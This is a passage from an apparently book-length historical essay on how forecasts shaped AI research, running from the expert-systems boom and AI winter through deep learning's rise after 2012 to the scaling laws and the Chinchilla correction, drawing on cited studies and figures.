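Feigenbaum's narrower claim partly came true. XCON did useful work for years, and tax-preparation software is descended from expert systems. Companies built rule-based processing into databases and network security, often under names such as "business logic". Senator counted 30 papers in 1989 and still 18 in 1996 at a conference that accepted only AI applications in actual use, though not all of them described expert systems. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. If Hendler is right, AI researchers probably remember the period as less successful than it was.

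Strategic Computing also paid for good work on speech recognition, and its vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University laid the groundwork for later self-driving cars. ICOT finished a prototype with about 1,000 processors, which by its own account ran some reasoning programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised these gains (Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*). Another outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, credits the project with connecting Japanese researchers to colleagues abroad, but says its fixed ten-year schedule suited industrial development better than basic research. The chip industry's roadmap had worked with fixed dates because engineers already knew roughly what the next step required. ICOT knew enough to schedule the construction of a parallel computer, but not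 the discovery of how to make one intelligent.

### Whether the collapse restored variety

The AI winter of the late 1980s ended a lot of commercial investment and made research grants harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh argues that AI nevertheless became more pluralistic, because the loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for others. Several gained ground:

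- Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, without first planning in an internal model as Shakey had.
- Genetic algorithms tried out many candidate solutions and repeatedly recombined the best ones.
- Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks represented how facts depend on one another, which let programs combine uncertain evidence without the double counting that MYCIN's formula allowed.
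- Statistical language processing replaced handwritten grammar with probabilities estimated from large collections of text.
- Neural networks returned with backpropagation, and by 1996 a Bell Labs network was reading handwritten digits in commercial check-processing machines.

Most of this work began before the crash. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been developing statistical speech recognition since the 1970s, and by 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. Pearl was working on Bayesian networks by the mid-1980s, and the revival of neural networks was under way by 1986. The crash probably made AI researchers more willing to adopt these ideas.

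They had survived the boom partly because their supporters didn't depend on the AI community for money or approval. IBM did not consider its speech research AI. Much of the neural network research took place in psychology and engineering departments, since AI textbooks of the early 1980s left out neural networks or dismissed them in a sentence or two.

A field can also look more varied just because its largest group has shrunk. Suppose 90 of 100 researchers work on approach A and 10 work on approach B. If 60 of those working on A leave the field, B's share rises from 10 to 25 percent without B gaining anyone. Haigh's examples show that other methods did grow, but the falling attendance is a reason not to treat variety alone as a sign of health.

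The earlier collapse of neural networks reduced variety, because it left symbolic AI with even less competition. A bust seems to increase variety only if it hits the dominant approach and if somebody outside that approach has kept the alternatives alive. It is also slow, and it hurts people who had nothing to do with the exaggerated claims. Haigh has seen no evidence that established AI professors left in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses. The shortage of grants mostly affected graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, some of whom might have worked on the neglected methods. None of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today, and some of their engineers' practical knowledge was presumably lost with them. A bust is therefore an unreliable way to correct crowding into one approach, and funding several approaches during the boom would have done less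 harm.

### What an observer could have known in 1984

The first two of the four links between a forecast and the decline of its rivals clearly held. Influential people believed in expert systems, or at least feared that Japan was right about them, and they moved money and labor accordingly. The third link failed because the added resources did not produce broad competence. The fourth is harder to judge. Neural networks had lost most of their support before the boom, so expert systems can't have caused their weakness, though the boom may have prolonged it. The boom did draw people away from basic research within symbolic AI. Schank complained in 1984 that startups and corporate contracts were more attractive than science, so fewer people were working on the hard problems. The forecast may therefore have been slightly self-defeating, but the technical obstacles were serious enough to explain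 the failure on their own.

The 1984 panel met to discuss whether expectations were too high. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which, within five years, the autonomous vehicles failed, the startups closed and nobody could get money for AI. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", but he considered it unlikely. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would hold up. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology. Much of the worst case happened roughly on Drew McDermott's schedule, except in Japan, where the government completed the project and paid for two more years of follow-up work.

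B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made the most accurate criticism, which was that people were looking at a few systems and "extrapolating that all it takes is more of the same". He mocked the idea that running 30,000 rules would be enough. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON, John McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much the companies were using them.

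These warning signs would not have been enough to predict the outcome, because big promises and few customers would also have counted against relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases had also started as a bold academic idea of disputed practicality, and startups with university ties were selling them at about the same time. Haigh compares expert systems with them because they became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies.

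A careful observer could still have separated the two forecasts about expert systems. XCON was good evidence that rules could be valuable in a narrow subject. Supporting the broader forecast required different evidence, such as a comparison showing that a system with 5,000 rules handled unfamiliar cases better than one with 500, or that later rules took no more work to add than the first ones. DARPA instead based its estimates on laboratory experiments, and it chose its military projects partly to find out whether the technology would still work at a realistic scale.

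## The return of neural networks and the narrowing of AI research after 2012

Neural networks came back in the late 1980s and then fell out of favor again. By the early 2000s, most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, preferred other methods. In 2012 a neural network with many layers won a major competition by a wide margin, and within a few years this approach, called deep learning, dominated the field. The 2012 victory is a poor example of a self-fulfilling forecast, because the approach had few believers and little money until then. Deep learning's later dominance is a better candidate, because so many people took up the approach that rival methods became hard to judge.

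### A small group with patient funding

The strongest competitor was the support vector machine, which sorts examples into two classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training one always finds the best solution for a given set of examples, and mathematicians could prove limits on its errors. Training a neural network came with no such guarantee, took a lot of trial and error, and was slow on the computers of the time. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that support vector machines also looked stronger on the benchmarks of the period, so switching to them was "locally rational".

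A few researchers stayed with neural networks while the subject was unfashionable, some of them with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it started a program on neural computation, which he directed and whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The grants were small, but CIFAR was unusual in committing them for years at a time and not insisting on early results. They paid for regular meetings of researchers who otherwise worked far apart. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way of training deep networks one layer at a time, which attracted new interest.

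This is the kind of insurance that Kitcher's model supports, and it cost very little. Without CIFAR, the approach would probably still have survived, but with fewer trained people and a later breakthrough. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland, who did not belong to the program, were training deep networks on graphics chips by 2010 and won a traffic sign recognition contest the next year.

### The ImageNet competition of 2012

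ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues paid online workers to label. An annual competition used it from 2010 to 2017. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, such as individual dog breeds, and then ran it on new images. The program could make five guesses per image, and the organizers counted an error if none was right. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011.

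In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest and got an error rate of 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which used no deep network, got 26.2 percent. AlexNet's score came from averaging several networks, but a single one, with an error rate of about 18 percent, would still have won easily. By 2015 the winning error rate, again from a deep network, was below 4 percent.

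Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe AlexNet as nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989, except that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Krizhevsky trained it in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, which any university could afford.

The first two links between a forecast and its fulfillment were therefore mostly missing. Few people who controlled money believed that large neural networks would win, and no large sums moved to them before they did. The AlexNet paper did forecast that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This was an early version of the scaling narrative, but the paper's error rates were a much better reason to switch to neural networks.

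### Why graphics chips mattered

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea's success depends on whether it happens to suit the available hardware and software. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it prevails for this reason and "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions".

Neural networks suited graphics processing units (GPUs) because many of their calculations can be done at the same time. If each of 1,000 units in one layer connects to all 1,000 units in the next, computing the second layer takes a million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with many small calculators can do thousands at once. GPUs have these calculators because games need to compute the colors of many pixels at the same time. An ordinary processor handles a few instructions at a time and has to fetch its numbers through a narrow channel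 to memory. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, with a paper from a year later that reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Supporters of neural networks had said since the early 1980s that they needed parallel hardware, but they couldn't create a market for it. Several parallel machines of the 1980s, including Japan's Fifth Generation computers, were better suited to logic programming. Later chips made for neural networks had too few customers to pay for repeated redesigns. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Under Moore's law, general-purpose chips also improved so quickly that specialized ones lost their advantage, as had happened with Lisp machines. Video game players eventually paid for the development of suitable chips, for reasons unrelated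 to AI.

The evidence for the first half of Hooker's definition is strong, since neural networks clearly needed suitable machines, but the evidence for the second half is much weaker. Her main example is a good idea that lost the lottery for decades, and this does not show that the idea was worse than its rivals when it finally won. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

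Hooker's argument is more convincing for the years after 2012, when the fit between chips and neural networks was no longer an accident. Google and Nvidia designed chips around the multiplications that deep learning uses most, because a chip has to stay useful for more than three years to be worth making. Newer ideas then had to run on hardware built for their competitor. Hinton ran into this problem in 2017 with capsule networks, which were meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. According to Hooker, they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's chips. Nobody has tried capsule networks on hardware made for them, and in that sense they are an untested rival.

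Software had a similar effect. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language. Some recalled that new students used to need six months to get started and now needed a few weeks, because they could build on shared code and ready-made networks. One of these networks was BERT, released by Google in 2018. By 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the field's main archive cited the BERT paper, while no other paper had ever been cited by more than 27 percent in a year. This is the kind of feedback Arthur described. Shared tools save everybody time, and they make it relatively harder to try something they don't support.

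### How benchmarks came to decide what counted

The ImageNet result could change so many minds because AI researchers had already agreed to settle arguments by score. Koch and Peterson trace this habit to speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared the field's appeal to investors with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and funding stayed scarce for most of the next 15 years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager at DARPA, proposed a way to fund such work without taking anyone's promises on trust:

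1. DARPA chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a way of scoring it.
2. Every team builds a program for the same task.
3. DARPA runs the programs on recordings that none of the teams has seen.
4. The most accurate program wins the grant, and all the teams have to explain their methods.

Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, organized the first contest in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical one from the company BBN, whose approach linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly. It won by a wide margin the next year, when five more teams joined, and the two results settled a debate that had gone on for years.

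Benchmarks spread from speech to most of AI, and they led researchers to value accuracy above other qualities. Koch and Peterson cite the learning curve as an example. This is a graph of how a program's accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Journals of the early 1990s often printed these graphs, which favored methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced them with tables of final scores, which don't show whether a method needed a thousand examples or a million.

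This kind of contest puts undeveloped methods at a disadvantage. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an established method has had years of tuning, which a new method has to match before its scores mean much. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but statistical translation dominated until about 2014, when computers, data and training methods had improved. Several of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed the emphasis on scores for the lack of funding for neural networks before 2011. Others thought that benchmarks had brought researchers together and helped them abandon methods that were elegant but didn't work. Both groups may be right, since benchmarks counted against neural networks in 2000 and in their favor in 2012.

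Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with one approach, one measure of success and a handful of leading organizations. They interviewed 45 people and searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five families of methods. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while those on the other families, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly level.

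They explain this mainly through incentives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest project is to improve the current record holder slightly. Large companies had a further reason to prefer bigger networks, which one Apple scientist described as the path of least resistance. Conceptual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while adding data and computing power brings fairly reliable, though shrinking, gains.

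The word "monoculture" suggests a more dramatic change than the measurements show. Koch and Peterson say that deep learning grew at the expense of other research, but the number of papers on other methods did not fall. Their share fell because the field was growing so fast. Most of the new work on neural networks must therefore have come from newcomers, as in the earlier example of the 40 newcomers, or from researchers writing more papers. Paper counts can't show whether the older methods lost students who would otherwise have taken them up.

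Koch and Peterson also concede that AI's most dramatic progress "came after, and largely because, it ceded autonomy to external actors". Narrow goals let researchers compare results quickly and build on one another's work without waiting for a theory. They think this challenges the belief that science needs free exploration to advance. They object to what the field gave up in exchange, including programs that people can understand and methods that need little data.

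### What a researcher gained by switching

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on individual incentives. It covers all 22,651 papers published from 2003 to 2022 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It tracks the 5,359 researchers who had published there before 2013, and so had started their careers before deep learning took over.

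For each researcher and year, they measured persistence on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. Take the titles and abstracts of the researcher's papers from that year, and those of all the researcher's earlier papers at the two conferences.
2. Draw a random sample from the larger group so that both have the same size, since short and long texts look different even when they are about the same thing.
3. Use a language program trained on scientific papers to score how similar the two groups are in meaning.
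4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the average.

The typical score was about 41. A researcher who kept working on the same problem but switched to deep learning would get a lower score, because the method had changed.

Each paper's impact is its citation percentile among papers from the same conference and year, with 100 the highest. Before 2013, persistence made no clear difference to impact. From 2013 on, each extra point of persistence went with a rank 0.16 to 0.20 percentile points lower. If a researcher scored 30 for persistence in one year and 50 in another, the papers from the second year would rank about 3 to 4 percentile points lower.

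That penalty is modest, and the same 20-point increase in persistence was also associated with roughly half a paper more per year. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the total still rose with persistence. Researchers therefore had a reason to switch if they wanted one famous paper, but to stay if their university counted publications. Most chose something in between. The most productive researchers and those in long-standing teams changed the least, which gave less established people an opening like the one that follows the death of a star scientist.

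The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 0.28 points by 2022. Lost citations therefore can't explain why the first researchers switched, although some may have seen the change coming. The growing penalty fits two explanations equally well. The crowd's move to neural networks may itself have increased the citations lost by staying away, or the method may have kept getting better.

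Bao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that persistence caused lower impact. Researchers chose whether to switch, and those who moved furthest may have had skills that transferred easily. If so, others would have gained less by following them. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The main estimates include only about half of the 5,359 researchers, because persistence can't be measured for someone who published in a single year.

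Topic popularity accounts for about a fifth of the penalty, because a paper on a declining topic has fewer potential readers. The rest could reflect better work by researchers who changed topics or the tastes of reviewers who had moved to deep learning, and the data can't separate the two. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2003 and carried on would also get a high persistence score, so the figures measure the penalty for staying with any topic, not specifically for resisting deep learning.

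### Whether the range of topics shrank

Researchers can agree on a method and still apply it to very different problems. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, a study that first appeared in 2020, measured the range of topics in AI papers posted online before peer review. They used a program to sort the papers into topics and calculated diversity in several ways. One measure combines how evenly work is spread with how different the topics are:

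diversity = Σ (share of topic *i* × share of topic *j* × distance between *i* and *j*)

The sum counts every pair of topics twice, once in each order. If two topics are 0.8 apart and each has half the papers, diversity is 0.40. If one topic has 90 percent of the papers, diversity drops to 0.14.

On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from around 2017 to 2020, although some versions of the analysis show a decline in those years. Deep learning therefore broadened the range of topics at first, probably because researchers could now use the same method on medical scans, translation and much else. This broadening is compatible with Koch and Peterson's results, because a field can take on more topics while using fewer methods.

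Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with universities. In equal samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online recommendations and making GPUs faster, while universities did more work on health and ethics. The difference is less certain for individual organizations, because only five of 18 estimates of the effect of being a company are statistically significant by the usual standard, and a few suggest that companies are more diverse. Some of the narrowest research programs belonged to MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, as well as Google and Microsoft, so prestige may narrow research about as much as commercial motives do.

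Newer measurements show a second wave of convergence, this time on large language models, the networks trained on text that run chatbots. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five major conferences:

| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | fewer than 340 | under 4% |
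| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer themes, most of all at ACL, the main conference on language processing. Older tasks there, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, have leveled off or declined. But the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, kept a share of about 6 percent from 2017 to 2025. As in the previous decade, the newest approach grew much faster than the rest, but the total amount of other work did not fall.

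The size of the shift depends heavily on how papers are counted. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the weaknesses of language models, used a language model to classify papers instead of searching for keywords. By its count, over 75 percent of ACL papers were related to language models by late 2024. About a third of those papers dealt with the models' limitations, so researchers who work on language models are not necessarily enthusiastic about them.

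Other evidence suggests that AI research is not narrowing. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a system for tracking new AI papers, concludes that the frontier is "broadening, not converging". It reports a stable topic entropy of about 7.9 bits, equivalent to the variety of about 240 equally popular topics. Studies based on conferences may also exaggerate the convergence, because older approaches survive elsewhere. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) found that journal articles give more attention to subjects such as expert systems, while conference papers favor deep learning and robotics.

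Communities that used to be separate are merging too. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that language researchers published about 80 percent of their papers at their own conferences until 2020, but 63 percent in 2025. General machine learning conferences now publish 31 percent, up from about 4 percent in 2015. Lotfi and colleagues consider such mergers a risk. Attention, the central technique in current language models, came from translation research, in a community that had kept its own problems and standards for decades.

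### The gap in computing resources

AlexNet beat its competitors using two graphics cards, and nobody could do the same today with a new kind of large model. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher surveyed in 2024 could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of those surveyed had no budget for renting computers online. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from a university. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, which would take almost 900 years on four of the same chips.

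The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that this divide has widened in recent years and is most visible between large companies and university laboratories. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Researchers have followed this spending into industry, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new AI doctorate holders go straight there.

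For most published research, though, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers using more computing power received more citations, but found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked at a university or a company. Most papers from both don't involve training a huge model. Public programs also help. A US pilot scheme for sharing computers supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

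In 2012, three people in Toronto were able to run the decisive test of neural networks even though most researchers were skeptical. A group with an equally unpopular idea today can show that it works on a small scale, but then has to persuade a company to pay for the large experiment.

### Whether the better method simply won

The obvious alternative to crowding is that researchers converged on deep learning because it worked better. Much of the evidence supports this. The ImageNet organizers scored every entry on images the teams hadn't trained on, and the deep network's lead was far too big to be luck. Deep networks soon won at speech recognition and translation too, so the result didn't depend on one test. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists still use the older methods where training a deep network is impractical, which suggests that people were choosing tools on their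 merits.

Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that calling one method "better" than another involves a value judgment. If method A is more accurate with 1,000 examples and method B is more accurate with a million, a competition with more than a million images will favor B, but a hospital with 1,000 patient records should still choose A. They argue that the rise of deep learning also changed how researchers judged methods, by making it normal to test them with plentiful data and computing power. They reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the computing power used for important results doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterward.

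Researchers had this argument in public in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize at NeurIPS and compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied that preferring a weaker method because it has a theory is like looking under a street light for keys you know you dropped somewhere else. If the goal is accuracy on tasks with plenty of data, LeCun had the better argument, and later results have strengthened it. Dotan and Milli's point still applies to goals that the competitions didn't measure.

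The merits of neural networks therefore explain why researchers moved toward them, but don't show that the right number did. Kitcher's argument for keeping some people on a weaker method still applies. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues thought it reasonable that people investigate a promising technique, but said that "it happens a little too much" and that everything else gets abandoned.

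Nearly all of the switch from other methods to neural networks came before the scaling narrative could have had much influence. That narrative became widely known between about 2017 and 2020. By 2018, when Koch and Peterson's data end, neural networks had already overtaken every other family of methods, and the leveling off that Klinger and colleagues found began in 2017. The error rates of 2012 are enough to explain why the switch started.

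The later move to language models has the opposite timing. Khanbayov and Kurban counted less than a tenth as many language-model papers in 2022 as in 2025, so over nine-tenths of the growth came after the narrative was well known. The true share is probably lower, because many researchers were already using BERT in 2021 without listing language models as a keyword. The steepest growth also followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone try a large language model, so while some newcomers were acting on a forecast about scale, others were responding to a product that already worked.

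## How scaling laws came to direct money and researchers

Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University gave the scaling narrative a formula in January 2020, when they measured how a language model improves with more training compute. The formula was an early scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the compute used to train it. It let companies estimate what they would gain from a larger model before they paid for it.

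### A formula for falling error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its error, called the loss, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the lowest loss a given amount of compute could buy was close to

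loss = (310,000,000 / compute)^0.050

The unit of compute is the petaflop-day, which is about 86 billion billion arithmetic operations. The formula gives these values:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of 10^−0.050, or 0.89). Cutting the loss in half takes about a million times the compute. These gains are small, but they were unusually regular. The pattern held as compute increased by a factor of about 100 million, and details such as the number of layers hardly mattered.

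Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the curve had to break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe for training larger models added new text too slowly. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, used 3,640 petaflop-days, already close to that point.

They also warned that a lower loss might not make a model better at useful tasks. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution to a math problem, and the last token is the answer. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 90 percent, the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but the average loss over the 100 tokens falls by only 0.02, or about 1 percent. The loss could fall by the same amount if the model got slightly better at predicting commas, which wouldn't help it solve the problem. The scaling law therefore predicted only the loss, and anyone who used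 it to forecast abilities or profits had to add assumptions.

### GPT-3 and an unpopular forecast

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss fell roughly as the formula predicted. It could also translate sentences or unscramble words after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 supported the old and unpopular idea that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. He wrote that researchers showed remarkably little interest. He had been doubtful himself, thinking that the gains might no longer justify the cost beyond about 100 billion parameters.

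Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the consensus in 2020 had been that GPT-3 was disappointing, because training such a huge model had only moderately raised its scores. Within half a year the GPT-3 paper had won a best paper award, and according to Gwern, researchers were claiming to have expected the result. Gwern is enthusiastic about scaling and may exaggerate how united the skeptics were. Still, most of the field was clearly not yet acting on the scaling hypothesis in 2020.

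Gwern predicted the technology correctly but misjudged how people would respond. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By 2022 several had built their own versions of GPT-3. He then predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and its competitors hurried to follow. Gwern writes that Google merged its two AI laboratories in response and told the combined group to focus on a rival language model, Gemini. This ended work on Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm.

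Like AlexNet, GPT-3 came before most people believed in its approach. But GPT-3 needed a few believers with money. Gwern cites an estimate of about $5 million for the training run, far more than a university group could spend on one experiment. OpenAI's confidence in the scaling curve probably brought the result forward by some years, because a laboratory without that confidence had little reason to pay for a model 100 times larger than the last one.

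### Why a predictable curve attracts money

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, says companies love scaling because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that buys more compute and data knows it will get a better model, but it has no such assurance when it asks its researchers for new ideas.

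A company can favor the safer choice even when it is worth less on average. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend. A larger training run will almost certainly bring a gain worth $150 million. A research project has a 10 percent chance of a gain worth $2 billion and otherwise brings nothing. The research is worth more on average, $200 million, but the manager who chooses it will probably have nothing to show for the money. If ten companies each funded an independent project of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. Each company still has a reason to leave the research to the other nine, since it may be able to copy whatever they discover.

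Scaling laws also help with planning. Laboratories can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they have to choose its design in advance. They can do this by running many small experiments, fitting a curve to the results, and extrapolating. They can also use the curve to estimate how many chips to order, much as suppliers used the semiconductor roadmap to decide which machines to develop.

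The low risk applies only to the loss, however. An investor also needs the lower loss to produce new abilities, and needs customers to pay more for those abilities than they cost to provide, but neither follows from the formula.

Sutskever dates the "age of scaling" from about 2020 to 2025 and says that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing. He thinks there are now more AI companies than ideas. His opinion deserves weight because he helped create the approach, but he also stands to gain if others accept it. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had by then raised $3 billion on the promise of research that larger competitors were not doing.

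The conference data in the previous section don't support the broad version of this claim, since the number of papers on other subjects kept growing. But Sutskever is mainly describing companies, which no longer publish much of what they try. He declined to discuss some of his own ideas in the interview for that reason. Publication counts can therefore miss crowding at the companies with the most compute.

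### What the wrong recipe cost

The 2020 paper also advised developers on how to use extra compute, but this advice was wrong. Developers can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token. They recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

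For two years, laboratories built ever larger models and hardly increased the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list the results and compare them with their own model, Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
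| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Some developers used even less data than the 2020 rule recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. The rule would have recommended about 390 billion tokens for that much compute, but the model's developers used only 270 billion. They may have been copying GPT-3's settings as much as following the formula.

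Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind, the Google laboratory that had built Gopher. They found the mistake in three steps:

1. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, varying both the size and the amount of text. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination with the lowest loss.
2. The results implied that size and data should grow equally, so that ten times the compute would pay for a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text. By this rule, Gopher was about four times too large.
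3. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4 percent, and a better training recipe let Chinchilla pass that about a year early.

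Researchers have since disagreed about what caused the error. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes during training. Engineers normally shrink it toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the shrinking for runs of about 130 billion tokens and estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through, before the rate had finished shrinking. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

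Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that a more important cause was how the 2020 paper counted parameters. The paper left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into numbers, because the curves looked cleaner without them. Embeddings are a tiny share of the parameters in a large model, but most of the models in the 2020 study were small. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. Leaving out the embeddings therefore made a 3.5-fold increase in model size look tenfold, and the best model size seemed to rise much faster with compute than it did. When Pearce and Song trained some very small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 without the embeddings and 0.49 with them, close to the 0.73 and 0.50 of the two original studies.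 Changing the learning rate schedule made little difference.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduced the 2020 result by copying its settings, including a parameter count that left out the network's final layer. Whatever the exact mix of causes, the mistake was in the measurements, and anyone with a moderate number of chips could have found it by repeating them.

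The cost can be estimated from a corrected version of the Chinchilla formula, which Pearce and Song take from Epoch AI:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / parameters^0.3478 + 2,085 / tokens^0.3658

The first term is the error that no model can avoid. The second is the error added when a model is too small, and the third is the error added when it is trained on too little text. For Gopher the second and third terms are 0.050 and 0.132, so most of its avoidable error came from a lack of data. For Chinchilla they are 0.081 and 0.075, for a lower total. The same formula implies that a better balance between model size and data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of the compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. If all three models cost as much per operation as GPT-3, the extra compute cost roughly $15 million in total.

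That is a small sum compared with later spending, but training was only part of the cost. A model four times larger also costs about four times as much to run, and engineers had spent two years on the difficulties of training huge networks. The mistake may also have discouraged groups that could have afforded a 70-billion-parameter model but not a 500-billion-parameter one.

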